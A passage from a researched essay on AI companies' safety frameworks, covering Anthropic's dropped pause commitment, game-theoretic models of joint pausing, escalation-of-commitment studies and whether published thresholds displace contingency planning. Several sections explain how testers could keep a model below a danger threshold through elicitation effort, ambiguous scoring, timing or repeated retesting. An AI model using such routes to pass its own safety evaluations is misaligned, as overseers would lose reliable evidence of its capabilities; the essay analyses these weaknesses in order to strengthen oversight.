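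The premise about careless rivals was also a forecast, since Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old exception would have covered that situation as long as the rival was at or near the threshold. It did not cover Anthropic reaching the threshold first, and thezvi, who thought the company was arguably in the lead by then, considers this the real difference between the two versions. Appendix A addresses the case where Anthropic leads, but only if the lead is clear.

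### Who had relied on it

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the central objection in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. He argued that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. If a company keeps its promise only when that is easy, the promise doesn't change what the company does.

People seem to have relied on this promise. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the bold type on the second page, and called the complaint lazy. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the company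 and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. The last charge is the most serious, because an apology in 2026 can't restore the political conditions of 2023. It is also the hardest to prove, since nobody knows what governments would have done otherwise.

Anthropic's employees gave different replies. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. That is a fair literal reading of his words, but it would have been little comfort to someone asking whether the company would stop. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn. Sam Bowman, another researcher, admitted that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like.

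Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, conceded the most, writing that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh on regulation. He said the original aim was to show that if-then commitments worked inside companies so that laws could later require them, and that one advantage of trying them voluntarily was that a bad idea would not end up in law. He thinks precise thresholds written years in advance did turn out to be a bad idea.

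Williams and Freund were less troubled than many others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But if informed outsiders expected the company to break its promise, the promise can't have reassured them much. Williams and Freund worry more that other companies may now weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as the precedent, without publishing reports like its new ones.

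Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that it should face consequences for having made the promise. In his view, only anger enforces a voluntary promise, and if critics forgive every breach that comes with a good explanation, the next promise will be worth nothing. thezvi takes much the same view, but credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Whether its pretraining delay of November 2026 meets that test depends on how long the delay lasts and how much it costs.

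### Time inconsistency

Economists have studied promises of this kind since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Kydland and Prescott called a plan **time-inconsistent** if it is the best plan today but requires an action that will no longer be best when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected happens in between.

One of their examples is a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the government needs no dams. But once a town stands on the plain, building the dams is better than letting it flood. People can see this coming, so they build the town. The threat fails because the government had no way to make itself carry it out later, even though it didn't lie and its aims never changed.

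Anthropic's promise followed a similar pattern. In 2023 it brought immediate benefits, and the company gave up almost nothing by making it because no model was near the threshold. The promise reassured people who feared an AI race and pushed the company's own staff to build better safeguards. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By 2026 the company already had most of these benefits, and what remained was mainly the burden of keeping the promise. A company that weighed the two again at that point would have been tempted to drop the promise even if everything had turned out as it expected.

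Anthropic gives a different account, saying that it learned things about the tests and about politics that it could not have known earlier. Both accounts may be true, but outsiders will struggle to tell them apart, because a company that dropped its promise only because it had become hard to keep would also say that it had learned something.

The usual remedy, which Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is to make a threat or promise believable by giving up the ability to go back on it. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees this knows the army will have to fight. Other methods include signing a contract with a heavy penalty, handing the decision to somebody with no reason to relent, and staking one's reputation in public. Anthropic relied heavily only on the last of these, and its board could release the company from the promise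 by amending the policy.

More binding commitments are not always better, though. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government knows which rule is right, and its only difficulty is sticking to it. Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0, as thezvi summarises it, is that AI companies know too little to choose binding rules wisely and will regret some of those they choose. The disagreement is therefore about whether it is more likely that a threshold written today will be wrong or that leaders who are free to reconsider it will talk themselves into going ahead.

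### Two companies and four numbers

An example shows why a company can keep a promise to pause jointly with a rival when it can't keep a promise to pause alone. Companies A and B have equally advanced models, and both have just reached a dangerous threshold. The numbers are invented and measure how much better or worse off A is than if both companies carried on and neither had promised anything.

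| What happens | Effect on A |
|---|---|
| A pauses and B carries on | −10 |
| Both pause | −2 |
| A carries on while B pauses | +3 |
| Outsiders catch A breaking a promise | −6, added to the result above |

Suppose first that A has promised to pause whatever B does, and B carries on. A would lose 10 by keeping its promise but only 6, all in reputation, by breaking it openly, so A breaks it. Better inspection would not help, because everyone can already see the breach. A would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it were above 10.

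Now suppose that each company has promised to pause if the other does, and B has paused. Keeping the promise costs A only 2. If A secretly carries on, it gains 3 by getting ahead, but outsiders catch it with probability *p*, in which case it loses 6. On average, cheating is worth

3 − 6*p*

to A. The promise holds if this is worse than −2, which requires 6*p* to be greater than 5, so *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. With a 90% chance of detection, cheating is worth −2.4 and A stays paused. With an 80% chance, it is worth −1.8 and A cheats. The same damage to reputation that was too small to enforce the solo promise can enforce the joint one, provided that somebody is watching closely. A heavier penalty would allow looser inspection: if a detected breach cost 10 instead of 6, a chance of detection just above one half would be enough.

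A must also believe that B will pause. If the companies have to decide at the same moment, outsiders always detect a breach, and A puts the probability of B's pausing at *q*, then pausing is worth −2*q* − 10(1 − *q*) to A. Carrying on is worth −3*q*, because A breaks its promise only if B pauses, in which case A gains 3 and loses 6. Pausing is better only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Two companies that would both prefer a joint pause could therefore still race if each is only 70% sure that the other will pause. Letting a company resume as soon as it discovers that its rival has cheated would make pausing less risky, because the company would lose only what it lost before the discovery instead of the full 10.

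The table leaves out how much A values preventing a catastrophe. If A thought the added safety from its own pause was worth more than 4, its net loss from pausing alone would be less than 6, and it would keep the solo promise. Much of the dispute over version 3.0 is about this missing number. Anthropic's collective-action argument implies that it is close to zero, or even negative if careless companies take the lead. Williams and Freund suggest one reason it could be higher: a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. Nobody has measured the effect of such a signal, because no leading company has paused alone under its published threshold.

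### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to turn the solo case into the joint one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), published in the same autumn as Anthropic's first policy. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
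3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Anthropic's promise lacked the third step. In 2023 the company committed itself to the second and hoped its example and evidence would bring about the third.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, each company pauses voluntarily, and public pressure is the only enforcement. In the example above, this leaves the penalty at about 6 and makes detection depend on luck. In the second version, the developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions, which could raise the penalty and would give each developer more reason to expect the others to stop. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their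 models fails its tests. This improves detection the most, because one organisation has inside access to every company. The fourth version is a law that requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities, and it is the only version that covers companies unwilling to take part.

Appendix A falls short of even the second version. Anthropic has said it will match its competitors if they all prove careful, but no competitor has agreed to anything in return, and nobody is responsible for checking whether they are careful.

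The scheme has its own difficulties. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products and could apply to the second and third versions even if the companies' motives are good. The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause and what it covers, perhaps by adopting a shared limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. When a developer reports a dangerous capability, its rivals learn that the capability is achievable and that the developer reached it first, which may make some of them hurry. A joint pause helps companies that are behind more than it helps the leader, so the leader may refuse to sign, or the others may call for a pause whenever they need time to catch up.

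If one serious competitor stayed outside the scheme, all the members would be in the position of company A in the solo case, pausing while a rival continued. A national law could cover every developer in the country that passed it, but the same problem would remain with developers abroad.

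## Do organisations stop when their own stopping rules tell them to?

Often they don't, and competition of the kind that worried Anthropic is only part of the reason. In experiments, senior executives kept failing products on the market even after setting their own conditions for dropping them. Rules worked better when someone else set them or a computer carried them out. A rule with unwelcome consequences can also discourage people from reporting that it applies. At one bank, a bad enough loan rating brought closer oversight, and lending officers avoided giving such ratings.

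**Escalation of commitment** is researchers' term for putting more into a failing or dangerous course because of what one has already put in. They have mostly studied it in ventures that lose money. An AI model can be both dangerous and highly profitable, so not all of their findings apply to AI development.

### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who divides a company's research money between two divisions. Some students chose which division to favour, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. In each group, some students then read that the favoured division had done well in the years since, and others read that it had done badly. All of them then decided how much of a new sum to give it.

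The students who gave the most had chosen the division themselves and then seen it do badly. A struggling division may well need more research money, so giving it more isn't necessarily a mistake, but its needs were the same whoever had chosen it and so can't explain why these students gave more. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since cutting the money would have meant admitting that the first decision was wrong, while adding to it let the students insist that success was still to come.

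Attempts to repeat the result have had uneven success. Singer and Singer (1986) used only the condition in which people are responsible for a choice that has gone badly, and they found no escalation. Some of their participants cut the failing division's money, and the rest gave the two divisions similar amounts. When Białek and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment in 2021 with 365 people, the participants invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analyses were registered in advance so that they could not be chosen to suit the data, found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may make people persist in some settings, but its effect is too unreliable to explain much by itself.

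The evidence that past spending sways people looks stronger. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pools 20 experiments on **sunk costs**, which are costs already paid that can't be recovered. It reports a large effect, especially for information technology projects. The average may be too high if researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish.

### Old beliefs and new figures

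In Staw's experiment, nobody could say for certain how much a student should have invested. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) avoided this problem by giving participants figures that showed stopping was the better choice. The 142 participants, about two-thirds of them full-time business students and the rest middle managers on a part-time course, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for large trucks.

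The forecasts were good, and nearly everyone favoured a launch. Participants then read a report on the valve's first two years. Its market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The market had grown faster than expected and the sales staff were happy with the product, but market share mattered far more to profits than growth did. An analyst calculated that keeping the valve would earn much less than the guaranteed sum from dropping it and selling the machinery. The researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or been pessimistic about it from the start. Of the other 130, 68 kept the valve on the market.

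The researchers also varied how closely people were tied to the first decision. Some made it themselves and were likely to reach senior management if the valve succeeded. Others gave anonymous forecasts to a boss who made the decision, and were told that they had spent the next two years on an unrelated project. People who had made the decision were more likely to continue, but once the researchers accounted for what each person now believed about the valve's prospects, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The main cause was their earlier optimism, which made them read the new figures too favourably. People whose careers did not depend on the valve could make the same mistake if they had expected it to succeed.

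Taking the decision to stop away from whoever started a project may not solve the problem, because most people inside the organisation may have come to share that person's hopes for it.

### Shoreham

Organisations face pressures to persist that laboratory subjects do not. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into four groups. *Project* causes are features of the venture itself, such as a long wait for any return or a high cost of closing it. *Psychological* causes include self-justification and interpreting bad news favourably. *Social* causes arise from other people, for example when a manager has defended a project in public and would lose face by abandoning it. *Structural* causes develop when jobs, contracts and political alliances come to depend on the project, so that ending it would disrupt much of the organisation.

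By 2012 researchers had been proposing and testing such causes for more than 35 years but had made little effort to compare them systematically. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to examine the many causes in the literature and the power of the rival theories. A remedy aimed at one cause, such as a manager's pride, could leave the others untouched.

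Ross and Staw's 1993 study traces the causes through one project, the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. The local electricity company announced the plant in 1966 at an expected cost of about $75 million. It had spent more than $5 billion by the time it agreed to abandon the plant in 1989, and the plant never entered commercial service.

The company had ordinary reasons for optimism at first, because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power looked cheap. Delays and new safety rules then raised the cost, but the company had publicly defended the plant and could believe that each setback would be the last. Eventually it had so much money at stake that abandoning the plant threatened its survival. By then the county government had refused to help plan for an evacuation, and the plant needed an evacuation plan to get its licence. The company finally gave up the plant under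 a settlement with New York State that let it raise its prices and stay in business.

A project can overrun like this even when each decision looks sensible at the time. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $1 billion and the engineers expect to need another $600 million to complete it. Finishing is then the better choice, however much the company has already spent. If the company spends the $600 million and the engineers again expect to need $600 million, finishing is still the better choice. After five such rounds, the company has spent $3 billion on a plant worth $1 billion, although each decision was right given the estimate at the time. Its mistake was to keep trusting estimates that had repeatedly been wrong. Under a rule set at the start, such as a limit on total spending, the earlier overruns would have counted towards the decision to stop.

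Researchers chose Shoreham because it was an extreme case. Companies that cancel a plant after two years attract less study, so Shoreham can't show how often organisations fail to stop. It does show that changing a few executives' minds may not be enough, because the electricity company also needed a way to survive stopping, and that came from outside.

### Rules, newcomers and automatic sales

Researchers have also tried to make people stop sooner. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to reduce commitment to a losing project. Some were meant to reduce people's need to justify themselves, and others to make them weigh the evidence more carefully. The results favoured making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, judging people on how they decided rather than on the outcome, and setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project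 missed them. AI companies do something close to the last of these when they publish thresholds.

Experiments with senior executives were less encouraging about rules that people set for themselves. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked executives whether to continue with a product whose launch had gone wrong. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, between 45% and 100% chose to continue, depending on the condition. The researchers also gave the financial information to 20 academic experts, all of whom chose to stop.

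Boulding and colleagues tested five aids to the decision. Better information did little, and so did having executives commit at launch to decision rules they had specified themselves. Committing them at launch to a rule that was already fixed worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still. Neither of these two aids reduced commitment to the product to the level of the control group, and even in that group 14 of 41 executives kept the product.

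It isn't clear why the source of a rule matters so much. People may set themselves lenient rules, or feel free to reinterpret a rule they wrote because they remember what they meant by it. Either would be a problem for safety frameworks, since companies write their own thresholds and can usually amend them.

A new decision-maker may not always help. In the valve experiment, people who had not made the launch decision still persisted if they had formed high hopes for the product. A newcomer should therefore help most when they have not already been led to expect success. An executive from elsewhere in the same company may already share its optimism, even if they had no part in the original decision.

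In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (2016), Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy ran a trading experiment that separated making a rule from carrying it out. They studied the **disposition effect**, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen more readily than shares that have fallen. They gave 72 students at the University of Konstanz 2,000 points each to invest in six imaginary shares over about 30 rounds. In every round, each share rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each share had its own fixed chance of rising, from 40% to 60%, which the players didn't know. A share that had fallen a long way was therefore more likely to have a low chance of rising, so a sensible player would sell it.

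One group could only buy and sell by hand. A second group set an upper and a lower price limit when they bought a share, and the computer sold it if the price reached either limit. A third group set the same kind of limits, but the computer only notified them when the price reached one, and they had to make any sale themselves. Players in the second and third groups could revise their limits in any round, or make them so wide that they had no effect. The table gives the average share of opportunities that players took, where each unit held in each round counts as one opportunity.

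| | By hand | Limits with a reminder | Limits with automatic sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to sell at a gain that players took | 14.1% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Opportunities to sell at a loss that players took | 5.9% | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Difference (the disposition effect) | 8.2 points | 8.8 points | −10.6 points |

Automatic selling made players about four times as likely to take a loss and barely changed how they handled gains. The reminder had no detectable benefit. Players who received it had also thought about when to sell, written down a price and been told when the share reached it, but they still had to make the sale themselves when they least wanted to.

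These players and the executives all set their own rules, but the players may have benefited because a computer carried theirs out. It sold the share without asking, whereas the executives still had to decide whether to drop the product. Players could buy the share back at once for the same price, but they generally didn't. Their reluctance to act now worked in favour of the rule, because keeping the share required a new decision.

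The experiment was small, with 22 players per group in the main comparisons, and average earnings were about €17. In the automatic-sale group, 7 of the 22 players set no effective limits but still sold losing shares fairly readily, so the benefit wasn't limited to those who used automatic sale fully. Those seven players' results didn't differ reliably from those of people trading by hand, but so few players provide little evidence either way. Automating the sale of a share is also much easier than automating the closure of a large project. The best-supported lesson is narrow, that a plan with a reminder is much weaker than a plan that takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it.

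### The loan officers who avoided the trigger

All these experiments supplied the bad news. The executives read that their product had failed, and the computer had the price of every share. In a real organisation, somebody has to judge that things have gone wrong and report it, and may suffer from the consequences.

In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied this problem at a bank whose lending officers rated how risky each business borrower was. An officer who has approved a loan and dealt with the borrower for years may be slow to accept that the borrower is in trouble, so the bank had safeguards much like those that worked in experiments. When a rating became bad enough, the bank watched the loan more closely and could hand it to someone else.

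These measures, which the bank designed to correct over-optimistic judgement, did reduce escalation where it applied them. But the officer's own rating triggered them, which gave officers another reason to be over-optimistic. They could avoid closer oversight or the loss of a client by keeping a rating just above the threshold. The researchers found that officers avoided placing deteriorating borrowers in the categories that led to intervention.

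A loan officer can put off a downgrade without lying. A borrower's accounts arrive late, a large customer leaves, and the owner says that a new contract is nearly signed. The officer can easily defend waiting another three months for the next accounts, and then three more. Meanwhile the bank loses its best chance to demand more security for the loan or reduce what it has lent. Its records also show too few borrowers in serious trouble, so a manager reading them could conclude that the officers were choosing borrowers well when they were delaying downgrades.

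The study covers one bank, which did not assign its measures at random, so other differences between the loans may explain some of the pattern. Late downgrades also have more innocent causes. Arizent's *Banks intensifying loan review schedule find it pays off*, a banking trade press report, quotes a speaker who complained that people were still "waiting around until the last minute" to change loan ratings, and who suggested that they might find a full credit review daunting. One bank in the report, Washington Trust, had begun to discuss its loans every month and mark each one red, yellow or green. Changing a colour is easier for an officer than making a formal downgrade, so this could help whether officers were avoiding oversight or just work.

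The finding has an uncomfortable implication for anyone who writes stopping rules. A harsher consequence protects more people each time the rule applies, but it also gives those who report on the rule a stronger reason not to invoke it. Suppose that a strict rule prevents 90% of the expected harm whenever somebody reports that its condition has been met, but that people report only 4 in 10 of the cases they should. The rule then prevents

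0.9 × 0.4 = 36%

of the harm overall. A milder rule that prevents 60% of the harm in each reported case, and that people invoke 8 times in 10, prevents

0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent figures for AI companies. But they show that a strict promise to stop can protect people less than a weaker one if those who must report the danger would also lose from a stop. Giving the job of reporting to people who wouldn't lose from a stop would remove much of this conflict of interest.

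A published AI threshold leaves its testers as much room for judgement as the loan officers had. In the hypothetical biological trial described earlier, the company had to stop training if more than 10% of volunteers with the model succeeded, which means at least six out of 50. If five had clearly succeeded and a sixth had made a slightly impure product, whoever scored the trial would decide whether the company had to halt its main project. Testers also choose when to run a trial and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. A company could therefore stay below its threshold for months through a series of choices that each seemed reasonable.

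### When carrying on is reasonable

Some apparent escalation of commitment is sensible. If a project has already cost $900 million and needs another $100 million to produce something worth $400 million, it should continue, even though it will never recover its full cost. An observer who looked only at the total would call this throwing good money after bad. In *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?*, Gwern Branwen goes further, arguing that many supposed sunk-cost errors can be explained as part of a strategy for learning and that much of the rest is carelessness. But he accepts that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations, and suspects that they may be unable to fix it.

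Continuing can also be right while evidence is still coming in. Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous ability, and that a quick test flags 90% of those models but also 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about 19% of the flagged models (45 of 235) would be dangerous. A company that abandoned every model after one bad result would usually be abandoning a harmless one, so it has good reason to test again.

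But retesting only after bad results makes a company more likely to miss dangerous models. If the company acts only when a model fails twice, and the two tests err independently, false alarms fall from 20% to 4%, but the proportion of dangerous models it misses rises from 10% to 19%, because each has two chances to pass. A third test after two failures would raise that proportion to about 27%, and a company that keeps testing until it gets an acceptable result will eventually clear almost any model.

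What the company does while it waits for the second result also matters. Anthropic's 2023 rule was to stop training before checking for a false alarm, which would have let it learn more without adding to the danger. The executives with the failing product could treat waiting as a gamble with their company's money, but when an AI developer keeps training or selling a model during the checks, people outside the company share the risk without having agreed to it.

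Another objection is that laboratory participants differ from a board of directors. Most of them know the company only from a few pages and decide alone, within about an hour. Real directors have legal duties, expert advisers and colleagues who may disagree, which could make them more careful than a student with a case study. But they also have careers and reputations at stake, and a real project keeps producing new reasons for hope. The executives who read about the failed launch did worse than the academics, so seniority did not help there. The bank and Shoreham cases are more realistic than any experiment, but each covers only one organisation.

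### Which causes AI companies share

An AI company spends heavily on a model before it can know the most important facts about it. Some dangerous abilities may become apparent only near the end of training. By then the staff have high hopes, the leaders may have promised investors a new model, and customers may be planning around it. The larger effect of sunk costs in information technology projects, if it is real, is a further reason for concern, because training a model is more like a software project than like making valves.

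Some differences between AI companies and these earlier cases make it easier for AI companies to stop. A company that pauses a training run can save the unfinished model and resume later, whereas the valve company had to sell its machinery. The company mainly loses time, along with the use of its chips and any ground rivals gain. A training run is also much shorter than the 23 years of Shoreham, so fewer jobs and contracts can come to depend on any one model. More of them depend on the company releasing new models regularly, which makes pausing all its work much harder than abandoning a single run. AI companies also employ people to look for danger, some of whom joined because they expected the company to stop when it found any.

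The most important difference, which makes stopping harder, is that an AI company may profit from continuing. Managers who ignored the evidence that the valve was failing hurt their own employer. A model, however, usually crosses a safety threshold by becoming more capable, which may also make it more valuable. A company that continued could therefore be judging its commercial interests correctly while imposing the danger on everyone else. Training its managers to ignore sunk costs would not help, because they wouldn't be making that mistake. A new manager with no attachment to the model could also decide to continue, based on the company's accounts alone.

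The same difference makes the reporting problem worse than it was at the bank. The bank as a whole wanted to know which loans were going bad, even if some officers preferred not to say, so its senior managers had good reason to check the ratings. In an AI company, senior managers may share the testers' wish for a result below the threshold. Williams and Freund had this incentive in mind when they defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

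The record so far doesn't show how strong the incentive to avoid reporting is. Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, which doesn't in itself require a halt, as one would expect if mild consequences make people readier to report. But OpenAI assigned its Critical level to Astra even though that level calls for a halt. Because both companies did report, these cases don't show how often companies avoid reporting. To measure that, an outsider would need to see the test results that came close to a threshold and how the staff argued about them, and companies publish little of either.

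## Do public safety thresholds displace planning for the day they are crossed?

Public safety thresholds may displace this planning, but no one is known to have measured this directly at AI companies. Oil and chemical companies have published safety documents that reassured outsiders but did little to prepare the companies or change their behavior. Anthropic, by contrast, built new safeguards because its policy required them. But those safeguards allowed it to keep releasing models, so they are weak evidence that it was ready to stop.

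### How a threshold could displace a plan

**Crowding out** happens when one safety activity reduces the effort people give to another. A published threshold could crowd out a contingency plan by satisfying legislators and journalists, who then stop pressing the company for details.

The threshold could also make people inside the company feel the matter is settled. An engineer who would otherwise ask awkward questions about a pause may assume whoever wrote the framework has answered them. Or the planners may know nobody has answered them, but expect the company never to need a pause because the threshold looks distant or they think the safeguards will be ready first.

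These problems need different remedies. If outsiders are too easily satisfied by a threshold, they can ask to see the plan as well. That would help less at a company whose planners don't believe they will ever reach the threshold, since they would probably write a plan they never expected to use.

The opposite claim is that a published threshold works like a deadline and forces a company to have its safeguards ready in time. Both could be true of the same company, because it could hurry to finish its safeguards without planning what to do if they are late.

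### An oil spill plan for calm seas

The best-documented examples of hollow emergency planning come from the sociologist Lee Clarke. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) examined the plans that companies and government agencies had made for such an accident. The most relevant belonged to Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms. About two-thirds of the plan's 248 pages were maps and equipment lists.

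Alyeska had planned for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, not much smaller than the real one, but only because state regulators insisted, and it called such a spill "highly unlikely". Its scenario assumed a light wind, seas below five feet, perfect communications, and agencies that all knew what to do. Under those conditions, Alyeska expected to recover half the oil at sea and leave only 5% in the environment.

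On the night of the spill, Alyeska's barge was not carrying its floating barriers, and reloading them delayed it by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, when they needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour were keeping ships and aircraft away.

The state's environmental regulator had approved Alyeska's plan and developed none of its own. Its commissioner later admitted that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry". This fits the idea that a public document can satisfy outsiders who would otherwise demand more or do more themselves.

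Alyeska had once employed a team solely to prepare for and respond to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. Clarke attributes the change to growing confidence in the whole system, which had gone years without a catastrophe. Alyeska might therefore have reassigned the team even if it had never written a plan, so this may not be another case of crowding out.

A good response was also possible without a plan. Alyeska had promised to protect Sawmill Bay, an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of even a much smaller spill. When no major organisation did so for several days, local fishers pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay themselves.

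In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke calls plans like Alyeska's "fantasy documents". His other examples include the US Postal Service's plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war and plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. In an article on the Shoreham nuclear plant, Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations use such plans to justify dangerous systems "to themselves and to others", so the plans can reassure people inside the organisation as well as outside it.

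The book is less clear about whether these documents make anything worse. In a review, Guillén (2001) points out that Clarke sometimes treats them as having no effect on an organisation's daily work, and elsewhere argues that they make the organisation less vigilant and less willing to learn. Only the second effect would be crowding out. Guillén suspects that the second claim is correct but wanted better evidence for it. He also notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

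Unlike an AI threshold, Alyeska's document was already a contingency plan, so requiring an AI company to have such a plan wouldn't be enough. The company might plan only for favorable conditions, assuming that its test results would be beyond dispute, its customers would wait patiently and its rivals would pause as well.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's *Responsible Care* programme resembles AI safety frameworks more closely, because companies set their own targets and judged their own progress. The industry launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme began in response to outside demand. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations impose them in industries that the public and government distrust.

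The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company decided how much pollution to cut and how. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used official emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

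Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. Because members may have differed from other companies in ways the data missed, King and Lenox also ran a version that controlled for each firm's or facility's fixed characteristics. In that version, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but the test was not very sensitive because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped its members improve, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

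The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to non-members. If so, membership gave companies some relief from scrutiny, as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they needed the protection more. But members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

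The association had invited the public to "track us". PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) describes how campaigners telephoned 187 member facilities with seven basic questions. At 72 of them (39%), they couldn't reach anyone who would answer. PIRG was a critic of the industry, but whether someone answers a question is fairly easy to record. The industry later tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

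King and Lenox show that companies can adopt a prominent public code without improving faster than their competitors. However, they measured pollution, not readiness for an emergency. They also don't show that the code took staff or money away from something better, which crowding out would require.

### Announcing a goal, planning for it and having a backup

Psychologists have tested more directly whether announcing an intention weakens it. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments on intentions tied to who people wanted to be, such as an aspiring lawyer's intention to read law periodicals regularly. People did less to carry out such an intention if someone else had taken notice of it than if others had ignored it. The effect appeared in everyday life over a week and in two laboratory experiments where participants had opportunities to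 act.

In one of the laboratory experiments, the effect appeared only among people who were strongly committed to the identity. In the fourth experiment, Gollwitzer and colleagues found that people whose intention others had noticed felt, too early, that they already were the person they wanted to become, which may explain the effect. Similarly, a company's leaders might see themselves as more responsible after publishing a safety framework, and so be less willing to do the dull work of planning a pause. If the result carries over, the companies that care most about being seen as responsible are the most likely to neglect that planning.

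Other research suggests that if-then wording helps. In *Setting One's Mind on Action*, Gollwitzer (2015) describes his 2006 meta-analysis with Paschal Sheeran of close to a hundred studies of **implementation intentions**. These are plans that tie a specific response to a specific cue, such as "whenever I sit down at my computer, I will continue writing my manuscript". On average, they improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.61 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan would do better than about 73% of people without one.

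Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour less than planning does. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that strengthened intentions by a medium to large amount. Behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations, which on the same assumption puts the average person ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. This figure and the one for planning come from different kinds of experiment, so the difference between them doesn't measure what planning adds.

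The if-then commitments in safety frameworks resemble these plans in form, but many lack the part that seems to make the plans work, a specific action to take when the condition is met. The would-be author can start writing as soon as she sits down, but when a company promises "if the model can do X, we will have adequate safeguards", somebody must still decide how to achieve that. A clause requiring named staff to stop a training run within 72 hours would be much closer to what the psychologists tested. The meta-analysis therefore supports writing a detailed contingency plan, but it offers no evidence that publishing a threshold leads a company to write one.

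Conversely, planning for failure can crowd out pursuit of the main goal. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) ran three experiments and found that people randomly assigned to think through a backup plan did worse at their main goal because they wanted it less. The participants unscrambled sentences to earn a reward such as a free snack, according to a consultancy's summary, *The downside of backup plans*. *First Evidence for the Backup Plan Paradox*, a separate study that included a ball-throwing task, found a "preliminary indication" of similar harm.

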